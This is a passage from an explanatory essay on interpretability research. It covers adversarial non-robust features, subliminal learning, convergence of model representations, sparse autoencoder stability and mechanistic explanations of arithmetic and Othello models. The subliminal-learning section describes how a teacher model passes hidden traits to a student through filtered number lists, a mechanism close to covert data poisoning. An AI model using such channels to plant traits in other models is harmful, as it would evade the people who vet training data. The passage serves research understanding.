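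If the alterations had meant nothing outside the first classifier, the new network should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. The researchers also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
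| Altered, with the same new label for a whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong, so the new network must have learned mainly from something else. This version also answers the objection that a little visible information may have leaked into the random labels, because here visible information could only lower the score.

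Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures (network designs) on pictures altered using one of them. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. We would expect this if they all relied on similar faint patterns. But not every adversarial example contains such a pattern. Nakkiran built some that did not transfer to other networks, and training on them did not produce a good classifier.

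So at least some of the patterns are in the data and not accidents of one network. But the training and test pictures came from the same collection, so some patterns could still reflect how people gathered or processed the pictures.

### Networks with other objectives

A feature that truly describes an object should be useful whatever a network is learning to do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this standard in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks on pictures built to contain only robust or only non-robust features, using four objectives: naming the class, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden parts, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary pictures.

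On Tiny-ImageNet, another photograph collection, non-robust features scored 0.645 when the objective was to name the class but only 0.141 when it was to remove noise. Robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861 respectively. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four objectives was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Similarly, adversarial examples fooled other architectures trained to name classes but rarely fooled a network with the same architecture and a different objective.

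Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one objective, similar to a backdoor, which is a meaningless mark that triggers a chosen answer. The comparison seems too strong, because a backdoor works only if somebody adds the mark, while the networks in the 2019 experiment succeeded on unaltered photographs. A network that learns to fill in missing parts of an image may also ignore a very faint pattern because learning it would hardly improve its score, even if the pattern predicts the class. Still, a pattern that helps with only one task is much narrower than most human visual concepts.

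### How unfamiliar are the patterns?

Some non-robust features may be small pieces of familiar things. A dog's nose or a cat's whiskers help identify the animal, but altering a few pixels is enough to disguise them. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested this by training networks on altered pictures with random labels, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on pictures in which only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would do no better than chance.

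Accuracy was 21 to 23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 24 to 31% on ImageNet pictures, where guessing gives 11%. With the stricter fixed labels, accuracy was 11 to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24% on ImageNet. The stricter CIFAR-10 result is only slightly better than guessing, but the ImageNet result is hard to explain unless some faint patterns belong to larger, visible ones. The experiment does not show that all of them do.

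People also respond to some adversarial changes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool ten networks at once. They showed each picture for about 63 milliseconds to 38 people, who had to choose between two labels. In some trials neither label was right. For example, an aeroplane might be altered towards "dog", with "cat" and "dog" as the choices. In these trials, people chose the label favoured by the alteration more than half the time.

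When one of the labels was right, people made more mistakes with the alteration than with the same alteration turned upside down, so poorer image quality can't explain the whole effect. But the alterations were large enough to notice, and people with unlimited time generally weren't fooled. The study therefore doesn't show that people use the invisible patterns from the 2019 experiment.

When Elsayed and colleagues altered one picture of a cat to fool more networks, they thought it looked more like a dog. The observation was informal, but it suggests that patterns which work in many networks may be closer to human concepts than patterns which work in one.

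This evidence suggests that non-robust features are a mixture. Some are parts of noses and whiskers, which lacked an explanation because people have the concepts but had not realised that the networks were using them. The remaining patterns could include an unfamiliar concept, but nobody has yet shown that a person can learn one and use it on new pictures.

### Useful patterns that mislead

Buckner points out that a non-random pattern may still be an artefact, a regular product of the way a method processes its input, rather than a property of the thing in the picture. Lens flare is an example. A viewer can use the flare to work out where the light source is, even though there was no flare in the scene.

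The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump in a signal overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. People need to know this to use the overshoot safely, because they could otherwise draw a false conclusion from an accurate predictor.

Artefacts can have short explanations in familiar terms. Early image-generating networks produced faint checkerboard patterns, which researchers traced to the step size of one operation and then learned to reduce. But a pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people miss.

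Buckner suggests looking for the pattern with many different methods and checking whether altering it changes anything else. A lens flare in a photo fails the second test, because painting over it doesn't dim the lamp. If altering a pattern that a network finds in proteins changed how they fold, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is not a mere artefact.

Trying many methods works only if they differ in whatever produces the pattern. Lens flare would pass as part of the scene in a test on fifty brands of camera, because every camera has a lens. Buckner acknowledges that researchers who don't know which part of a network produces a pattern won't know which part to vary.

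### Traits that pass through numbers

In the second puzzle, the signal mostly stays within one family of models. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal.

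In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student was the open model Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 10,000 number lists. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The effect was fragile, though, and the share was only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the lists in training.

Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with different starting weights. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for the skill of counting letters. The teacher had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student built on the same model improved at counting after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student whose teacher had no special training.

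The usual explanation is that a teacher and student with the same starting weights react to training in the same way. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) develops the mathematics, and a simplified version is short. Suppose training has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On an unrelated input, its outputs change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A student at the same starting point has the same J. One small step towards the teacher's outputs shifts the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two shifts is

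Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. Training the student to copy the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move it in the teacher's direction, and can also give it the teacher's preference for wolves. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, identified much of what the teacher model passes to the student. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar one. When they removed this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. They suggest that the direction has some effects common to many models, such as more talk of cats, and others that vary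 between models, such as small changes in the choice of numbers. Only models that share the second kind of effect can pick up the preference from the numbers.

Some claims about the mechanism have not held up. Nief and colleagues trained student models with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect vanished when they trained every weight, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect in a smaller model with every weight trained.

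### How much do the models need to share?

Tang and colleagues also found that the signal crosses weakly between separately trained models. They used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ in only one respect. They trained students many times with different settings and counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. In each comparison, this would rarely happen by chance in more than about 6% of runs (arithmetic).

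| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
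| OLMo: different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The gains cover only the successful runs, so the typical effect across all runs is smaller. Experiments with fewer runs could easily miss effects of this size, which may be why earlier studies found no transfer. Identical models still have a large advantage, but in OLMo, sharing the training data helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights.

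Part of the signal is also simpler than it looked: it is just which numbers the teacher uses most. Tang and colleagues made lists by drawing numbers at random, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's answers. These lists preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier work on other models, so frequencies can't explain the whole signal in every model.

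A fondness for wolves is an ordinary trait, and only the way it reaches the student is strange, so none of this requires an unfamiliar concept. Subliminal learning looks like a case where an explanation was missing and researchers have partly supplied it with ideas they already had. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the acquired trait from the changes in the student's weights, using directions for ordinary words in the original model. It also warns that most experiments can't show whether the student has come to like the animal or merely has it in mind.

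### Which comparisons count

"It works in another model" can mean several things, depending on what was different about the other model.

| What researchers change | What becomes less likely if the signal still works | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The random starting weights | An accident of one training run | A quirk of the data, architecture or objective |
| The training data | A quirk of one collection | A quirk that many collections share |
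| The architecture | An artefact of one design | An artefact of a step that all the designs use |
| The training objective | A shortcut that serves one task | A quirk of the data that helps with several tasks |

Testing on new data is especially important. Suppose that every picture of a horse in a collection has the same photographer's watermark. Networks with new starting weights, architectures and perhaps objectives could all learn to use the watermark, so it would transfer very well even though it is not a new concept. Testing the networks on pictures from another source would expose the problem, but using more pictures from the same photographer would not.

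Even models trained on different data have a lot in common, because most text and photographs come from the same world and culture. They may all have learned which numbers people mention often, or that boats usually appear on water. So the fact that a signal works in many models is not evidence that it uses a new concept.

A real pattern may fail to transfer because the new objective doesn't reward a network for learning it. Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model were good teachers but poor students, and that swapping the two roles could greatly change the strength of transfer. Researchers should therefore try several models in both roles before they conclude that a signal is confined to one model.

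Changing one thing at a time between models shows what the signal depends on. Changing everything at once is the hardest test, and a signal that passes it is a good candidate for teaching to people. If a signal disappears when the model is retrained from new starting weights, it is a poor candidate, because people don't share the model's weights either.

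## Do separately trained models form the same concepts?

Some researchers claim that the similarity extends beyond single signals, and that separately trained models come to organise what they learn in the same way, perhaps the same way as people.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The broadest version of this claim is the natural abstraction hypothesis. The introductory AI safety website AISafety.info explains it using a wheel. Describing the wheel's atoms exactly would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a few, such as its size and how fast it turns, are enough to predict how it affects things some distance away. The hypothesis is that most things can be summarised in this way, that ordinary human concepts are roughly these summaries, and that other minds will converge on the same ones because they are the most efficient.

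One objection is that the best summary depends on a mind's senses and goals. A woodworm is affected by how soft and damp a cart wheel's wood is, but the wheel's shape hardly matters to it. AISafety.info replies that distant things affect almost any goal, so a mind that mostly wants to build great cars may still have to learn how materials behave under high pressure. This reply is more convincing for minds with ambitious goals than for those with needs as simple as a woodworm's. AISafety.info also concedes that specific human moral codes are unlikely to be natural abstractions, that the hypothesis has no good technical definition yet, and that there are no data on generally superhuman systems.

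The hypothesis says that human concepts are natural abstractions, but even if all of it is true, people may not have every natural abstraction yet. Nobody had the concept of an electron in 1700, although it would have summarized the world as well then as it does now. A model could be the first to find another such concept.

Models could also share concepts that people lack. Language models all learn by predicting text, and they read far more of it than any person could, so they might all form a concept of some pattern in writing that no reader has ever noticed. Finding the same concept in every model therefore wouldn't show that people have it too.

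### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

One of their tests used 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each picture, the researchers found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model, and the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption according to the language model. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten similar pictures. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

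Other measures are global and compare the similarities between all the items at once. A popular one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also rises with model size, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size can raise the score even when two models have nothing in common. Larger models use more numbers to describe each item, and when there are many numbers and few items, CKA is well above zero by chance. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, one from each model. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs that could match by chance, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

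The correction is to shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a lighthouse might be paired with a caption about a football team. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffle many times, repeat the search for the best layers each time, and find the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. They then rescale the real score:

corrected score = (raw score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

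Negative corrected scores count as zero. Suppose a small language model scores 0.28 and its chance score is 0.10. Its corrected score is 0.18/0.90, or 0.20. A large model scores 0.52, but its chance score is 0.40, so its corrected score is 0.12/0.60, which is also 0.20. By this measure, the two models are equally similar to the vision model, and the large model's higher original score came entirely from its size.

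Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on neighbour overlap, because two random lists of ten neighbours share about 1% of their entries regardless of model size. The models did not agree on exact distances, even among near neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

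The overlap is small but above chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 15 pairs of vision and language models. With 256 pictures, the typical pair shared 9.1% of its ten nearest neighbours, compared with 10 out of 256, or about 3.9%, by chance. With 16,384 pictures, it shared 0.85%, compared with 0.06% by chance. Part of the fall is to be expected, because picking the same ten pictures out of 16,384 is a much finer test than picking them out of 256. Even so, vision and language models are clearly far from representing the world in the same way.

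### Did the correction remove something real?

Shi and colleagues also argue that the correction can remove evidence of global convergence. Suppose one layer has a raw score of 0.50 and a chance score of 0.10, and another has a raw score of 0.45 and a chance score of 0.40. The best raw score, 0.50, comes from the first layer, but the best score after shuffling, about 0.40, comes from the second. The correction therefore adjusts the first layer's raw score using the second layer's chance score, which gives 0.17. Using the first layer's own chance score would give 0.44.

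They tested this on four families of language models. The figures below are rank correlations between a language model's size and its best CKA score with vision models.

| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

It would be strange if larger LLaMA models really became less like vision models, and the trend did not disappear for Pythia. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, the corrected trend had the same sign as the original in all four model families.

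Their own results are also fragile. The LLaMA-1 trend still reversed when they corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, which they had not expected. Scaling the activations differently reversed the BLOOMZ trends in the middle layers, for both neighbour overlap and CKA. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, which would fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. Their conclusion that global convergence "remains open" therefore seems about right.

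A third group thinks the contrast between local and global is misleading. Neighbour overlap checks only which items are close to each other, while CKA also depends on the distances between them, so the two measures differ in more than scale. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capability. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement weakened at both scales.

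This suggests that models converge on structure more than on geometry, but the evidence for global structure is weaker than it appears. The shortest set of links connecting all the items always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but a trend with model size has not been established.

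Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why neighbours match better across models than distances do. They suppose that each item has a few attributes, and that models represent the same attributes but weight them differently. A lighthouse and a harbour would then be neighbours in any model that represents the sea, but the distance between them would depend on the weight given to "sea". In support, they found that sparse features often match better across models than the activations they come from. They also found that common words match better than rare ones, presumably because models have more data to learn them from. If so, a concept that depends on rare data may fail to match even when both models have partly learned it.

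### Two dictionaries for one model

Neighbour overlap shows that two models group items similarly, but not which concepts they use. To compare concepts, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on each model and look for features that both autoencoders learn. This works only if autoencoders trained repeatedly on the same model learn the same features.

Dictionaries trained on the same model often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the dictionary's random starting weights. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the model's activations. They counted a feature as shared if both directions closely matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary. Only 30% of features were shared for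 a dictionary of about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one of about 33,000 features from the much smaller Pythia 160M.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Even with nine dictionaries of the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training and some older autoencoder designs gave more overlap, and larger dictionaries gave less.

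Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 dictionaries of one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These results are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the matching rule was looser because it compared only the directions used to rebuild the activations.

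Unstable features mattered little individually. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features were also more often about surface details, such as fragments of words.

Taken together, however, the unstable features of one dictionary covered much the same region of the activations as those of another. Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in a three-dimensional space, and another includes the direction (1, 1, 1). This direction is an equal mixture of the first three, but its cosine similarity with each is only 0.58, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so it would count as having no match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, though they caution that it may not explain every unstable feature.

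They also ran a control on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of its features could still score well, but hardly any of the features were stable. Checking whether a feature reappears therefore helps test whether it is real, and a convincing description can't replace that check.

### Shared dictionaries and translated features

Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this with four language models from different families, each with about a billion weights. Each model has its own way of converting its activations into dictionary features and back, but each feature has to serve all four models. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries.

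Part of this success comes from the training, which rewards the dictionary for rebuilding one model's activations from another model's features. This pushes the models towards common features even if they would not otherwise have had them. Ognev and colleagues got a stronger result when they froze the dictionary and attached a new model from another company. The frozen dictionary described that model as well as a dictionary made specially for it.

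Feature descriptions written for one model also worked fairly well for the others, so a feature can mean roughly the same thing in different models. But the models did not always use a shared feature in the same way. Scores for how features related to inputs and to outputs had correlations of only about 0.5 between models.

Automatic labelling found no clear description for most of the shared features. It found a description that was clear in at least one model for 17% of them, or 30% when it made a separate attempt for each model. The rates were no better for features from ordinary dictionaries, so the low rates were not due to the features being shared. Some of the undescribed features could represent unfamiliar concepts, but the labelling method may have missed familiar ones.

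Model stitching does not need a common dictionary. Researchers fit a formula that translates one model's activations into another's, with each output a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran the first half of a small model, translated its activations, and ran the remaining layers of a larger model from the same family on the result. When they stitched the small version of GPT-2 to the medium version, the prediction error was 11% higher than the medium model's own and nearly identical to the small model's. When they stitched a Gemma model with 2 billion weights to one with 9 billion, the error was 39% higher than the larger model's own.

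They also translated steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These vectors made Gemma answer in another language. The translated vectors worked about as well as the receiving model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, so a translation that is good on average may still fail for a particular feature. The models in each pair also came from the same family and had the same training data, so these results are weaker evidence of convergence than a match between unrelated models would be.

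### How to read a failed match

Suppose that researchers find a feature in model A but not in the dictionary they trained on model B. They should first check how often the feature turns up in new dictionaries of model A. If it appears in only 30% of them, a dictionary of B would probably miss it most of the time even if B had the same concept. Someone who thought it 50% likely that B had the concept should lower that to about 41% after the failed match. If the feature appears in 95% of A's dictionaries, the same failure should lower the estimate to about 5%. (Both figures assume that B's dictionary would find a shared concept as often as a new dictionary of A does, and would never report a false match.)

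The next step is to look for the concept in B without relying on the dictionary. Researchers can translate the feature's direction from A to B by stitching, or collect texts that activate the feature in A and train a probe to recognise them from B's activations. They can also check whether a combination of B's features matches it. If any of these methods works on new texts, B has the information, though it may not use it, and its dictionary just divides that information differently.

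Model B should also be at least as capable as A and trained on similar data. A smaller model is likely to lack an advanced concept, and a model that wasn't trained on certain rare texts may lack a concept learned from them. A missing counterpart suggests an accident of A's training only if the feature is stable and none of these methods finds a counterpart in any of several suitable models.

A successful match needs a control too, since a flexible enough translation between models can find a counterpart for almost anything. Researchers can repeat the comparison with shuffled texts or a randomly initialised network and see how often it still succeeds. The best candidates for alien concepts are features that pass these controls, appear in several unrelated models and still have no good description. A teaching test could then show whether people can learn them.

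## Have better tools explained behaviour that once looked inexplicable?

A feature that has no good description today may get one when somebody uses a better tool or asks a better question. This has happened with networks that do arithmetic or play board games, and to a lesser extent with networks that read X-rays.

### Adding on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. A clock does the same with 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock it shows 2. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon answered all of those correctly. It did badly on the rest until about 10,000 rounds of training, when it suddenly got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and nobody could say what the network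 had learned.

The tool that solved the puzzle was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. It showed that the network relied on only five of 56 possible frequencies. For each frequency k, the network places a number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113. It then uses trigonometric identities to combine the angles of a and b, and scores every possible answer c with a weighted sum of five terms:

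cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each cosine equals 1 at the right answer. With a single slow wave (k = 1), an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. With the five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2 (arithmetic).

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five frequencies from those scores, the network's loss fell by 70%, and removing any one of the five raised it. Some details remained unexplained, since a simple wave formula did not fit 79 of the 512 neurons in the main layer well. Still, people have known this trigonometry for centuries, so this was mostly a case of behaviour that had not yet been explained.

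Other networks do the same sums differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the first method the Clock and describes another, the Pizza, in which the network averages the two points on the circle and works out which "slice" the average falls in. Any two opposite points average to the centre, so on a 12-hour clock this method cannot tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The network solves this by using several circles with different spacings. In one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores that came from each main circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

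Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for later study. Their threshold for a circle was strict, so the rest may include networks with imperfect circles as well as networks that use different methods.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these methods are versions of a single algorithm, which resembles identifying a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each frequency narrows down the answer as a remainder does, but less precisely, and the network chooses the answer that fits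 all the frequencies.

The same group then concluded, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong's team had published and found nearly identical structures in the networks' first layers. Both networks add the two points, as the Pizza method requires. The conclusion depends on a theorem whose assumptions they tested on many networks, but no independent team has confirmed it yet.

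This revision keeps the circles and the frequencies but changes the account of how the network combines the two numbers. The good fit to the outputs had not settled that step.

### The wrong order for multiplication

When researchers applied the Fourier transform to networks that multiply, the networks seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a long explanation with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that the result looked this complex only because the researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

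For example, when divided by 7, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then the list repeats. The remainder 2 has the exponent 2, and the remainder 4 has the exponent 4. Multiplying them means adding their exponents to get 6, which is equivalent to 0 because the list repeats every six steps. The exponent 0 gives the remainder 1, which matches the remainder when 2 × 4 = 8 is divided by 7. The exponent is called a discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition.

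With the numbers in their usual order, none of the network's 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency. When Nguyen reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, 496 neurons in the same network did, and four frequencies stood out in the embeddings. A behaviour that had looked too complex had a short explanation in textbook mathematics.

The evidence is less complete than for addition. It consists of patterns in the weights and activations, and no experiment removed the four frequencies to see whether the network would fail. The mechanism also appeared in only about 80% of training runs, so about a fifth of the networks still lack an explanation.

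### Mine and yours

In the board game Othello, players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them in a line between two of their own. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board or the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) examined whether the model keeps track of the board anyway. It reports that nonlinear probes could read the colour of each square from the model's activations, while linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, did poorly.

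*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the nonlinear probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares in the trained network and 26.2% in a network with random weights. This difference is good evidence that training had created the information. But the linear probes failed, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated, nonlinear form.

The probes did poorly because they had to classify each disc as black or white, but the network plays both sides in turn and represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Nanda found this in a personal project, described in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Once the labels were changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards.

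Simple algebra shows why the labels matter. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe that can read both perfectly still cannot read the colour. A nonlinear probe can read it because it can multiply the two.

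The network also uses this information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that changing the board along these directions changes the predicted moves accordingly. By contrast, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer version that also represents the board linearly and plays legal moves about 95% of the time, but does not use that representation to choose its moves.

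How OthelloGPT works out the board and the legal moves is messier. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, build on earlier findings of very local rules. One neuron responds when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it helps mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. They automated the search for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one late layer, the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) well.

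Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its former value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The model therefore does use the rules, but in about two-thirds of the positions with the pattern, something else kept the move's probability above that level. Singh and colleagues note that their trees would miss longer rules, continuous quantities and mechanisms that track captured discs.

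OthelloGPT is a mixed case. How it represents the board had not been explained until researchers changed two words in the labels. How it chooses moves looks more complex. A tree with four levels of questions can have 16 endpoints, so the trees for the 913 neurons could have up to about 14,600 in total. Many of these are probably the same rule applied to different squares, so a template such as "a line of yours that ends in mine" might shorten the list considerably.

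### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, so it was unclear whether they used a general method or memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that they do neither. The neurons that mattered most each implemented a simple heuristic, such as responding when a number falls within a certain range, and together these heuristics accounted for most of the models' correct answers. On this view, adding two numbers is a small example of behaviour that is hard to explain because it is complex.

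A year later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a more orderly account of similar models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, which together form a kind of helix. For 27 + 45, the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, because 7 + 5 goes past 10 and ends at 2. When they changed the helix, the models' answers changed too. They did not work out exactly how the models' layers turn the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum.

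The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 7 repeats its response every 10 numbers, and adding waves on the circles can roughly reproduce that pattern. If most of the heuristics can be built from the helix in this way, the long list of heuristics has a short explanation. If many can't, the helix explains how the models represent numbers but only part of how they add them.

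A good experiment would be to use the helix alone to predict what each important neuron does on new sums, then count the neurons for which the prediction fails. That count would measure how much of the behaviour is still a collection of separate rules.

### Recorded race in X-rays

The least complete explanation is for a task whose rule nobody knows. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained image models to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.91 and 0.99. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.95 means that 95% of the time, the model scores a random patient of a given race higher for that race than a random patient of another race. Doctors knew of no sign in the images that would reveal a patient's race.

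The researchers tested several possible explanations, and none came close to explaining the result alone. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the mix of diseases gave 0.61. But if scores are bell-shaped, we can calculate that a model combining 25 independent cues, each with an AUC of about 0.63, could reach 0.95. The tests therefore rule out each tested cue as the whole explanation, but they don't rule out a combination of many cues.

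Lotter reported in 2024 that some of the signal models use to predict race from chest X-rays comes from how hospitals take and process the images. In two large collections of X-rays, these technical factors influenced the models' predictions, partly because they differed between groups of patients in the original data. To that extent, the models were using familiar information that researchers had not thought to check.

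No one knows how much of the signal would remain if every patient had been photographed on the same machine with the same settings. If the AUC fell to 0.5, which is chance level, differences in machines and settings would explain the result. If it stayed high, the remaining signal could be one anatomical pattern that doctors have never noticed, or dozens of weak ones. Dozens of weak patterns seem more likely, because race is a social category with no single anatomical definition.

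### What today's tools leave out

These successes required a lot of human insight. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would work on any behaviour, but they always leave an unexplained residual. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) found that this residual is not just noise. A linear formula could predict about half of it from the original activations, and larger autoencoders mostly struggled with the same passages of text as smaller ones.

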